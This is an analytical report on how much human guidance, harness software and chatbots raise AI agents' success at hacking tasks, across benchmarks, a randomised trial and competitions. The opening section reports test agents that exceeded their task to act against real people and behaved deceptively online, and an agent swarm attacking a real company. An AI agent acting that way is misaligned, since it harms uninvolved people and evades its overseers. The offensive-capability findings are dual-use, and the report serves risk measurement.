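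In August, AISI reported an incident of its own. Its agents had internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, they used it to take "sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task", according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI says several such incidents occurred across the sector. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents that year. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said that in some of the incidents models had behaved deceptively on the open internet.

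The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that agents can succeed against real targets as well as practice ones. Nobody had planted a way into the company, and no operator approved the attack. In 2025, Logan Graham of Anthropic had listed the need for human approval among the critical limitations of the GTG-1002 campaign, but by July 2026 at least one real intrusion had gone ahead without that approval.

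METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Few criminals could run that many agents for long unless somebody else was paying. A typical solo-agent evaluation instead uses one agent or a small team of sub-agents, with a fixed budget.

These incidents don't show how often attackers succeed. The companies and AISI disclosed them because agents had reached someone outside the test, and nobody has published how often agents tried to do this and failed. Most agents under test presumably never tried, since their task was to attack a practice target, whereas an operator's agent would target the real organisation from the start.

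The incidents have also changed the tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. It now limits internet access more tightly and monitors the agents while they work. The Astra models attacked Zero Energy without internet access, so they couldn't look up a flaw or download a tool, which an attacker's agent normally could.

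## Experiments that give an agent subtasks, hints or a human helper

An agent that stalls halfway through a network may need only a little help from its operator. To measure the effect of that help, researchers have to keep the target fixed and vary the help. Experiments since 2024 have tested forms of help ranging from written questions to a human supervisor, and the results range from no clear benefit to three times as many solved tasks.

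Some of that spread comes from differences in the kind of help. A helper can supply knowledge, such as a technique the agent doesn't know or a tool it wouldn't think to use. A helper can also narrow the search by telling the agent which target, file or stage to work on, or catch errors, such as a false result or a failed approach the agent keeps repeating.

### Questions written in advance

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on the same 40 professional-level CTFs with and without guidance. Unguided agents just had to find the flag, while guided agents answered a series of questions in order, the last of which asked for the flag.

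Zhang and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and had a working solution to every challenge. The questions don't state the solution, but they reveal much of it. In one challenge, the second question asks which file contains a certain flaw, and the third question names that file. GPT-4o got the second question wrong but still captured the flag. Zhang and colleagues therefore helped the agent mostly by narrowing its search, using solutions they already had.

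The table converts the published percentages into flags captured out of 40, with one attempt per challenge.

| Model | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22b | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |

Overall, the models captured 31 flags without the questions and 35 with them, out of 320 attempts in each condition. The one-flag difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that guidance hurt it. Guidance may still have hurt some runs because of the step limits. An unguided agent could use its 15 steps however it liked, but a guided agent had 5 steps per question, including the last one. A guided agent that needed ten steps to finish its attack after answering the earlier questions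 would run out.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the two strongest models three attempts at each challenge, using four versions of the agent. Guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations of model and version, and lowered it in none. GPT-4o had the largest gain, from 10% to 20% in one version. In the same version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 20% to 27.5% and solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours. Without guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

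Even then, most challenges remained unsolved. On the hardest one, the questions pointed towards the right technique and no model could carry it out.

### A person who reads the agent's reports

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) used a person instead of fixed questions to guide the agent. It tested GPT-4o on 33 deliberately vulnerable systems, some of which were simple exercises like those in a security course, while others had publicly known flaws. A human gave the assisted agent one subtask at a time. The agent worked on it alone and wrote a report when it finished or reached its step limit. The human supervising it then read the report and chose the next subtask.

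| Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exercises | 6 of 22 (27%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Systems with publicly known flaws | 1 of 11 (9%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| All | 7 of 33 (21%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |

The success rate was 42 percentage points higher with a human (C − S). The experiment doesn't measure uplift because it had no group of people working without AI.

Gioacchini and colleagues give an example of the subtasks. The human tells the agent to find the target, get in through a particular user account, look for a weak setting, and then keep looking. Later, the human points out that the agent has made a mistake and doesn't yet have administrator rights. These instructions narrow the search and correct an error, but they contain little technical knowledge. A person could give them without knowing the solution, except perhaps for the name of the account.

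The help made the most difference on the systems with known flaws. The solo agent found all 11 of these systems on the network, but it identified the vulnerable software on only about half because it relied on a quick scan alone. When a human set the subtasks, the agent identified the flaw in every case.

The human's judgement accounted for only part of the gain. The harness also cleared the agent's memory after each subtask and kept only the report, which Gioacchini and colleagues think helped the agent focus. A program could do this without a human. Even with help, the agent failed some tasks. In one exercise, it found the right way into a website but kept trying the wrong kind of attack, as it had when working alone. It solved one of the four cryptography tasks with help and none without.

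GPT-4o gained 42 points here, compared with 5 in its single attempt at Cybench. One likely reason is that a human who reads reports can respond to what has gone wrong, whereas the Cybench questions were written in advance. Another is that ready-made exploits existed for all 11 known flaws, so the agent had less to invent once it was looking in the right place. Criminals also mostly use known flaws, which makes the larger gain more relevant to them, but 33 tasks and one model are weak evidence for any general figure.

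### Software in place of a helper

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) replaced the helper with software of the same name. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers and counted a model as successful on a network if it reached at least one key computer or data file in any of five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 networks with an ordinary command line and a prompt that a security expert had helped to write. It succeeded on 37 with Incalmo.

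With Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another computer or extracting data, instead of writing commands for the target. Conventional programs turn that choice into commands, using established tools and a library of known exploits. Other programs record what the attack has found and work out possible routes through the network.

Since the model was the same in both conditions, it evidently could choose sensible next moves when something else carried them out. Singer and colleagues checked this by removing parts of Incalmo:

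| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| The model chooses the tasks and software carries them out | 37 of 40 networks |
| The model has no high-level tasks, only 19 ready-made low-level actions | 0 of 10, with each of ten models |
| One model chooses the tasks and other copies of a model carry them out | 0 of 3 |

The last row is the best evidence that execution was the problem, because the high-level choices were still available. When Singer and colleagues let a model carry out only one kind of task, such as moving between computers, the attack could still succeed on all three networks. The copies had at most ten interactions per task and might have done better with more.

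In the row with the low-level actions, those actions already worked, but the models couldn't combine many of them into a larger task. Faulty commands therefore don't fully explain the failures. "Execution" has to include combining actions, which comes between deciding to take over a server and typing the commands.

The agents also made planning mistakes. When Singer and colleagues read the logs of agents using the ordinary command line, they found that 47–90% of the tasks the agents attempted were irrelevant to the attack. Incorrect commands affected 6–41%, which they describe in one part of the paper as a share of all tasks and in another as a share of the relevant ones. Incalmo also narrows the search, because an agent with only five options has fewer irrelevant tasks to attempt. Without access to the programs that track findings and suggest routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer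 networks out of ten. The full system failed on three networks because of a planning mistake. The model didn't account for the fact that a scan from inside the network can find things that a scan from outside can't.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) also lists keeping a coherent strategy and deciding when to switch to another line of attack among the tasks that current models struggle with. Incalmo suggests that execution was the larger obstacle for the models of 2024 and 2025, and that they planned well enough once software had simplified their choices.

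An expert operator could have done much of what Incalmo does, such as picking the right tool, correcting a faulty command or remembering a password found an hour earlier. A harness can therefore replace some human help, and it runs without breaks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15. But people built their expertise into the software beforehand, much as the group behind GTG-1002 did with its framework. Anthropic noted that the developers of an earlier version of Incalmo had made some of its tools specifically for the test networks. The networks also had no defenders and contained only known flaws.

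### A named target or an open choice

In the experiments so far, the agent knew what it was attacking. *AI Agents vs Humans* describes what happened when Wiz, a security company, and Irregular took that information away. They built ten websites with weaknesses modelled on real incidents and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the agents were given one website at a time, they solved nine of the ten challenges, although on three of those they found the flag in only 30–60% of runs.

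The testers then pointed the agents at the whole domain that hosted the challenges. The agents solved fewer of them, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site, tried superficial tests and often abandoned promising leads, whereas the human tester narrowed the focus after finding something interesting. Naming the target therefore helps the agent, and most solo scores include this help without acknowledgment. The help was modest in this case, since a success without it still cost no more than about $10.

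The challenge that no agent solved required searching public code repositories for leaked passwords, but the agents kept attacking the website directly. A one-sentence hint from someone who knew where companies tend to leak passwords might have been enough for an agent to solve it.

Wiz and Irregular also tried an agent on a real investigation into how an attacker had entered a company's system. The agent got a few web directories as a starting point (about five according to Wiz, three according to Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*). It spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on them and found nothing. A human investigator then searched much more widely and found the exposed page in about five minutes. The human had watched the agent fail, so the comparison wasn't fair, but the case shows that a starting point can hurt an agent that treats it as the limit of its search.

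Wiz tested agents with narrower and broader assignments, plus one case in which a human took over. It concludes that human direction combined with AI execution is the best approach today. That may be right, but the experiment didn't test that combination.

### Do newer models need less help?

The results of two studies seem to conflict on which models benefit from guidance. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) uses ten practice machines to compare an existing agent with one whose software guides it through an attack. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) tests guidance on tasks where an intruder with limited access to a computer tries to gain full control.

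| Test | Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack trees, share of subtasks completed | Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| | Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
| | GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Privilege escalation, share of cases solved | Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% |
| | GPT-4o | 42% | 67% |

Attack trees greatly helped the weaker models but barely helped GPT-4. In the privilege escalation tests, guidance raised GPT-4o's score by 25 points but didn't help a small model, which lacked the hacking knowledge to act on it. The same small model reached 67% when other improvements were added to the agent as well.

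Perhaps the benefit of help first rises and then falls as models improve, because weak models know too little to use a hint and strong ones would have found the answer anyway. The point at which help is most useful depends on the task and on how much knowledge the help contains. GPT-4 completed only five of the ten practice machines, with or without the attack trees, so a small gain doesn't rule out a larger one from a better helper.

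Incalmo allows a more direct comparison across model generations. On one of its networks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with ordinary tools gave up before discovering any targets, according to Anthropic. Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo found them in seconds, and the newer Sonnet 4.5 found them with ordinary tools in about two minutes. Sonnet 4.5 could complete attacks on a minority of the networks without Incalmo, so the software had become less necessary, though it was still useful.

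Models may also catch more of their own errors. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at switching approaches when one failed. Wiz and Irregular used models from later in 2025 and still saw agents try variations of the same method where the human changed strategy, so the improvement was incomplete.

Older tests now leave little room to measure the benefit of help. Claude Opus 4.6's reported 93% on Cybench, for example, leaves at most 7 points to gain. Comparisons with the 2024 scores need some care because test conditions can differ. Anthropic, for example, tested Sonnet 4.5 on only 37 of the 40 challenges and also reported success within 10 or 30 tries. Models may need help again on harder tests. In FrontierCyber, which Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes, the model attacks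 real products with no planted flaws and isn't told where to look or how to attack. Running that test with and without a human helper would reveal much more about current models than the comparisons above, since even the 2026 privilege-escalation study used GPT-4o, which was then two years old.

### What a novice could contribute

Gioacchini and colleagues hope that human-AI collaboration will let people with minimal expertise test systems. Their experiment didn't compare skilled helpers with unskilled ones, so we can't tell how much of the 42-point gain a novice would have achieved. Some kinds of help require much more skill than others.

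| Kind of help | What a novice could do | What probably takes skill |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying knowledge | Pass on advice from the internet or another AI | Knowing which technique or tool fits the situation |
| Narrowing the search | Name one target and tell the agent to stay with it | Recognising which lead is promising, or that a blank page may hide something |
| Catching errors | Notice that a password fails or that the agent is repeating itself | Recognising a faulty exploit or an exaggerated finding |

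A novice could probably give a fair amount of the help in the AutoPenBench example, where the human mostly told the agent to continue, look further or fix a visible mistake. The Cybench questions, however, depend on an answer key, which nobody attacking a real company has. Catching errors is also harder outside a CTF. Wiz found that without a flag to confirm success, agents reported more false findings and exaggerated minor ones, so the operator has to judge how important each finding is.

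Novices have the least knowledge to supply, but the AI may not need it from them. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) claims this about PentestGPT, an earlier system in which the model recommended each step and a human carried it out, saying that the model's expertise lets people with a limited background do the work. A test by Singer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o and typed in the commands it recommended, and it gave up after at most six commands. In one run, it found a web server and advised looking for weaknesses, without suggesting how. That would have left a novice stuck, though an expert could have continued.

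That result concerns a person assisted by an old model. A novice who supervises an agent doesn't have to turn vague advice into commands, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the agents of April 2026 make offensive hacking possible for people without special expertise. Novices can also use knowledge that experts have built into a harness. Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code so that defenders could use it, and an attacker who downloads it gets the same library of exploits, though these may not fit the network they want to enter.

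## A randomised trial of people with AI, and its repeat with agents

A study of uplift needs a comparison group that works without AI, and none of the experiments on helping an agent had one. AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial with such a group to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues gave half of 157 people access to AI and found no clear difference in how often the two groups completed whole attack chains. Four weeks after that trial was published, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code had solved all of the same challenges, each in under an hour. The two studies differed in too many other ways to show that the people had limited the results of the first.

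### How the trial worked

RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants were either novices or "technical" people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. RAND chose at random who got AI, so the groups with and without it should have had about the same skill, patience and enthusiasm, apart from chance differences.

The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Three were end-to-end attack chains, which RAND divided into questions to see how far people got as well as whether they finished. Participants had eight hours.

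The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves, so they count as assisted persons.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Gain in speed among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
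| The harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The effects on completing chains and the differences in speed were generally not statistically significant. The speed figures also compare only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have given up, their times lower the AI group's average speed, and the true gain in speed is larger than the table suggests.

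Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40% (a fifth of the AI group, or roughly 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured C with safeguards in place, unlike AISI's tests of the Astra models. However, a criminal might try harder than a volunteer to get round a refusal.

### What a null result can exclude

A result that isn't statistically significant could plausibly be due to chance. There may still be a real effect, and how large an effect could go undetected depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed.

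Suppose that all 157 people attempted a chain, in groups of 78 and 79, and that about half of them finished it. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 16 points either way. If half of the participants were novices, the margin for novices alone would be about 22 points, and an observed gain of 18 would be compatible with anything from a loss of 4 to a gain of 40. (These are made-up completion rates and group sizes. Lower completion rates would make the margins narrower.)

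So a trial of this size can easily miss a large uplift on the easiest chain. It is even less able to show that novices gain more than technical people. The two groups' gains, 18 and 5 points, differ by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 31 points under the same assumptions. Aguirre and colleagues therefore call their evidence for a larger uplift among novices limited. They think it may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern from other studies in which AI helps the least skilled people most, narrowing the gap with everyone else.

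The null result on the harder chains is much more informative. Uplift is C − H, so it can't be larger than C, which is small if almost nobody with AI finishes. For instance, if 2 of 78 people with AI had finished a hard chain, C would be 2.6% and the upper end of its 95% interval would be about 9%, which would rule out an uplift of 20 or 30 points.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial of nearly the same size, with 153 participants. In it, 5.2% of novices with AI completed a series of laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of novices with only the internet. Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A simple calculation puts the effect of AI between a loss of 9 percentage points and a gain of 6. That interval is less than half as wide as in the example where half of the people succeed, because successes were rare in both groups.

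The RAND trial can exclude a large increase in completed hard attacks by people who have a 2025 chatbot and eight hours. The time limit matters because real intruders can work for longer. The intruder in the OALABS case used more than 1,000 agent sessions, and somebody who can return every evening for months may eventually complete an attack that a volunteer can't complete in a day.

### Help with getting started

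AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would raise performance at every stage. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

Onboarding uplift can be large even when it produces no extra completions. If a chatbot helps someone answer four of a chain's ten questions instead of none, the attack still fails. But that person has learned what a network scan is for and how to read its output, and may get further next time. A one-day trial can't detect this. RAND therefore advises AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. It also advises companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

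Everybody attempts the first question, but only those who get past it attempt the later ones, which could explain part of the pattern. If few people reach the seventh question, the trial has little chance of detecting a difference there, even if AI would help a great deal. The people who do reach it are also no longer a random selection. Someone who got there without AI is probably more able than someone who needed AI to get there, so comparing them will tend to make AI look less useful than it is.

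### Two other studies of people with AI

Meta had run a similar study in 2024, while preparing to release its Llama 3 models. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice system using a search engine but no chatbot, then an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty using Llama 3 405B, the largest of the models.

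With the chatbot, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert completed every phase in either hour.

Even these figures are hard to interpret, because everybody used the chatbot second. Participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would make the chatbot look better. Some were under more time pressure in the second hour because it ran into their meetings, which would make the chatbot look worse. Some were also reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. One answer that Wan and colleagues reproduce took 37 seconds to generate, so 20 like it would have taken about 12 minutes of the hour. RAND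 avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI.

The experts' comments are more useful than the averages. One expert said that "the AI is as bad as I am" at these challenges. Another said that the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits. That fits the later Incalmo experiments, in which models could choose sensible moves when software carried them out.

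Wan and colleagues also tested Llama 3 as an agent, in 85 runs against a Windows server. It scanned the network efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. The agent and the people had different targets, so the two results don't give a proper value for C − S. Still, such an agent could have given an operator little help in 2024, and the employees must have done most of the work beyond scanning themselves.

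*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, reports the clearest positive result. ("Script kiddie" is slang for a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's programs.) In the trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, with either code written by mid-2025 models or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71).

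Che and colleagues also analysed the results task by task and found weaker evidence. The code group completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. But the estimated probability that a random person from the code group would do better than a random person from the internet group was 59%, with an interval from 46% to 72%. That interval includes 50%, which would mean no difference, so the analysis is inconclusive. They attribute this to having only eight tasks.

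This is compatible with the RAND trial. Che and colleagues counted steps, which picks up small improvements that counting completed attacks misses. They had also split each task into steps, which experts checked for feasibility, so the novices may have had less to plan. The steps looked harmless on their own, and the models rarely refused them.

Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, the weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best ones. Some of that may be regression to the mean, because people ranked at the bottom by one score include some who just had a bad day and will tend to do better next time whatever help they get. But novices also gained more than skilled people in the RAND and Meta studies. None of these findings is strong alone, but together they make it fairly likely that the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 modestly helped beginners with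 the early parts of an attack, and helped skilled people less.

### The same challenges, given to agents

Sperisen and colleagues reran RAND's challenges in 2026 using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved all of them, including the chains that almost nobody in the trial had finished, at a total cost of less than $20 in API charges. The researchers wrote simple instructions without any meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only occasionally, when a program had stopped responding.

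The agent did this run almost alone. Of the four jobs that people and agents divide in real intrusions, the researchers chose the target and did a small part of the repairs, and the agent did the rest. A harness could probably have done the researchers' share of the repairs by stopping any program that ran for too long.

In at least one run, Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so the run took less time and money than it would have on a fresh copy. They think the same could happen in real networks, where an agent might build on an earlier break-in that the victim never fully cleaned up.

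They conclude from these results that people who can install Claude Code can now solve all the challenges within an hour, without any hacking expertise. They add that installing it is getting easier, partly because a chatbot can explain how. If so, a chatbot may help beginners most by showing them how to get an agent running.

No novices took part in the repeat, so the conclusion about them is an inference. The researchers' simple instructions support it, as does the OALABS case, in which a low-skilled intruder used an agent to get into at least 14 companies. But the researchers had advantages that don't show up in their instructions. They knew that every challenge had a solution and what a solved one looked like, and they could tell when a program had stopped responding. A novice might think a stalled program was still making slow progress and wait, or might stop a slow run that was about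 to succeed.

### Three changes at once

With chatbots, people almost never finished the harder chains. With hardly any human involvement, agents finished all of them. That looks like the case in which the person holds the AI back, where C is lower than S. But the two studies differ in at least three respects:

| | The trial | The repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Several models from 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
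| Interface | Chatbot | Claude Code, which runs commands itself |
| Person at the keyboard | Novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers |

The newer models might account for the whole difference. AISI's tests show that models working alone have quickly become better at hacking, and advice from Opus 4.6 in a chat window might have got many of the participants through the harder chains.

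The interface might also explain it, since Incalmo made a similarly large difference without changing the model. RAND could have tested this in 2025, because Claude Code was already available. GTG-1002 was using it for espionage the month the trial began.

The people are harder to assess. Novices with a chatbot can misread an answer, mistype a command or give up, and none of this can happen when an agent works alone. Some evidence from biology suggests that such problems greatly reduce what people achieve with AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The tasks didn't involve hacking, but the study shows why a trial should also test the AI alone. Otherwise, when a person with AI fails, researchers can't tell whether the AI didn't know the answer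 or the person didn't manage to get it from the AI.

### Chatbot uplift and agent uplift

The two RAND studies are about different quantities, both of which people often call "uplift". The trial measured chatbot uplift, which is C − H for people with a chatbot. The repeat suggests that agent uplift, which is C − H for people who supervise an agent, is now very large on these challenges, because H was close to zero on the harder ones and an agent needs little help with them.

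With a chatbot, each step can fail because the advice is wrong or because the person fails to carry it out. In a hypothetical attack of ten steps, the advice is right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and nobody gets a second try.

| Who carries out the advice | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| A novice who manages 80% of steps | 76% | About 6% |
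| An expert who manages 99% of steps | 94% | About 54% |
| An agent that makes no further mistakes | 95% | About 60% |

The advice is equally good in every row, but the novice with a chatbot hardly ever finishes. Switching from a chatbot to an agent makes the novice about nine times as likely to finish and barely changes the expert's chance. Real differences will be less neat, because agents also make mistakes in carrying out a plan, as the Incalmo experiments showed, and experts can reject bad advice. But the example shows how a trial of chatbots could find little uplift among novices just before agents produced a lot of it, even if the models' knowledge of hacking had hardly changed.

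An operator's skill may still matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. This doesn't prove that expertise caused the difference, because these were ordinary sessions and experts may have brought tasks that suit an agent better. If the pattern carries over to hacking, experts could gain more from agents than novices do on difficult targets, the reverse of what the chatbot trials suggest.

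### A trial that could separate the effects

To find out what the human adds, researchers would have to hold the model constant and vary the rest. They would recruit novices and experts and randomly give each person no AI, a chatbot or an agent to supervise. The same model, with the same safeguards, would power both the chatbot and the agent. It would also attack the same targets alone, with the same limits on time and spending as the supervised agents. The results would then allow five comparisons:

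| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| People with a chatbot, minus people without AI | Chatbot uplift |
| People supervising an agent, minus people without AI | Agent uplift |
| People supervising an agent, minus people with a chatbot | The effect of the interface |
| People supervising an agent, minus the agent alone | What the human adds or takes away (C − S) |
| Experts supervising an agent, minus novices supervising one | The value of the operator's skill |

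Somebody has to write the agent's instructions for the solo runs. If a researcher writes them, a difference between C and S could come from the initial wording or from what the operator did later. One solution is to give each participant's first instruction to a second agent and let that agent finish without help. If novices' poor instructions are what limits their results, the second agents will do badly too.

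The trial would also need nearly 600 people, almost four times as many as RAND had. Two levels of skill and three arrangements make six groups, and each group needs about 98 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 points when about half of the attempts succeed. Measuring C − S takes fewer people, because solo runs cost only a few dollars and researchers can repeat them until they know the agent's success rate quite precisely. About 49 novices and 49 experts with agents would then be enough to detect a difference of the same size. Scoring steps as well as completed attacks, as Che and colleagues did, would help further.

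RAND's challenges, which were too hard for people with chatbots, are now too easy for agents and would no longer be suitable. The ideal target is one that the agent takes over in about half of its runs, so that an operator can either improve or worsen the result. RAND recommends concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders, although these cost more to build and the results depend on the defenders' skill. Using an AI defender that behaves much the same way against every participant would reduce that dependence. Researchers would also have to reset the targets completely between attempts, or agents would benefit from the progress of earlier ones.

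Speed may be the hardest problem. RAND's trial took five months to run and came out four months later, when better models were already on sale. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies. The solutions they describe include standard task libraries and infrastructure that tracks versions. With a shared set of tasks, researchers could rerun the solo agent within days of a new model's release, as Sperisen and colleagues more or less did. Testing the groups of people would still take months, and only the results from the group without AI would stay useful for long.

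## Competitions between people, assisted people and agents

Hacking competitions come closest to a trial that separates the effects of the person, the interface and the model, because people and agents attack the same targets. But competitors usually decide whether and how to use AI, so a difference between two groups may come from who chose to join each one.

### A campus contest with agents on the scoreboard

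In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues worked with researchers from IBM to study a 24-hour CTF on the campus of William & Mary, a US university. All 17 challenges were new, so nobody could look up solutions. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and got a chat assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5.

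The researchers also gave the challenges to agents working alone. They tested 12 configurations, combining four harnesses with the same three models, and allowed up to three attempts per challenge. The best configuration, a proprietary security agent running Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $96.32 in model fees. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, but a third harness with the same model scored only 900.

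The human teams included people using the chat assistant, so the scoreboard compares agents alone (S) with a mix of people without AI (H) and people with AI (C). It therefore doesn't show that agents beat people without AI.

Tang and colleagues conclude that agents did better than people in every category except reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The table averages their success rates for individual challenges.

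| Category | Human teams | All 12 agent configurations | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 47% | 50% | 3 of 3 |
| Forensics | 33% | 44% | 3 of 4 |
| Web | 7% | 21% | 2 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 20% | 17% | 2 of 3 |
| Other | 17% | 28% | 2 of 5 |

People lead in reverse engineering by only three points, and only because the agents' average includes the weak ones. People also did better on one cryptography challenge, which 63% of the human teams solved, compared with a third of the agent configurations.

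An agent's success may depend more on what a task requires it to do than on the task's category. Agents did best when they could write a program and run it. They struggled when a task required many tools or a long interaction with a website that changed in response to their actions.

### The person at the keyboard

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 chat messages and found that people rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the AI suggested. The median time between a suggested command and the user's next message with its output was 23 seconds. The challenge designer reviewed some of the conversations and thought these users were merely passing text between the AI and the computer, a job that a harness does faster.

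People also left out information the AI needed, such as error messages or what they had already noticed about the target. Tang and colleagues rated 23% of the prompts as high quality and 38% as low. Participants who reported more AI expertise used recognised prompting techniques more often than those who reported little (66% against 23%), succeeded at more of their tasks (62% against 27%) and ran into fewer AI errors. Novices received 91% of the refusals, probably because they worded legitimate requests badly.

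Some of the weakest teams gave the AI the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked less often than novices' requests in general. The strongest teams began by handing whole challenges to the AI, presumably to collect the easy points, and later split the remaining ones into smaller tasks. One participant came second among the competitors with no hacking experience by asking the AI to explain things and using the answers in the next request.

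Among people who knew little about hacking but had a lot of AI expertise, 91% solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those who had neither. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that skill with AI can partly replace knowledge of hacking. But they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI. Somebody who has solved more than ten is hardly a beginner at hacking, so the comparison may show little more than the value of practice.

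Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, found similar habits at CSAW, an international student-run security event with a contest for teams that use language models. They had a model sort 48 conversations, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked. The AI led the work in 29 of the conversations, which averaged fewer than two rounds. Conversations in which the person and the AI reasoned together averaged about ten. A short conversation can still be a successful one, since the AI may have solved an easy challenge at once.

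Tang and colleagues conclude that people's prompting and missing context were the main bottleneck, because agents with the same models outscored most of the teams. This comparison is better evidence than the one between the RAND trial and its repeat, where the agents also had newer models. But the agents differed from the chat users in more than their prompts. For example, they ran their own commands and never got tired. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions and reported the results of the best one, so some of that agent's success came from human prompting.

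### Stepping in after the agent has failed

The privately owned agent failed five of the 17 challenges. Its developers then guided it as it retried those five, a method Tang and colleagues call "pair hacking". The agent solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, higher than any human team's.

One of the two was a program that needed a screen to run. The agent had no screen and had spent its whole budget trying to start the program. A person with experience in reverse engineering told it to study the code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had stopped it from downloading, and later suggested that it read more of the code, and the agent did the rest of the work.

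The gain of two challenges in 17 (12 percentage points) is smaller than the 42-point gain in the AutoPenBench experiment, but GPT-4o had much more room to improve there. It also isn't clear how much of the two-challenge gain came from the developers' help, because the agent didn't get the same extra time to work alone on the five challenges. The developers helped only where the agent had already failed, so they couldn't have lowered its score.

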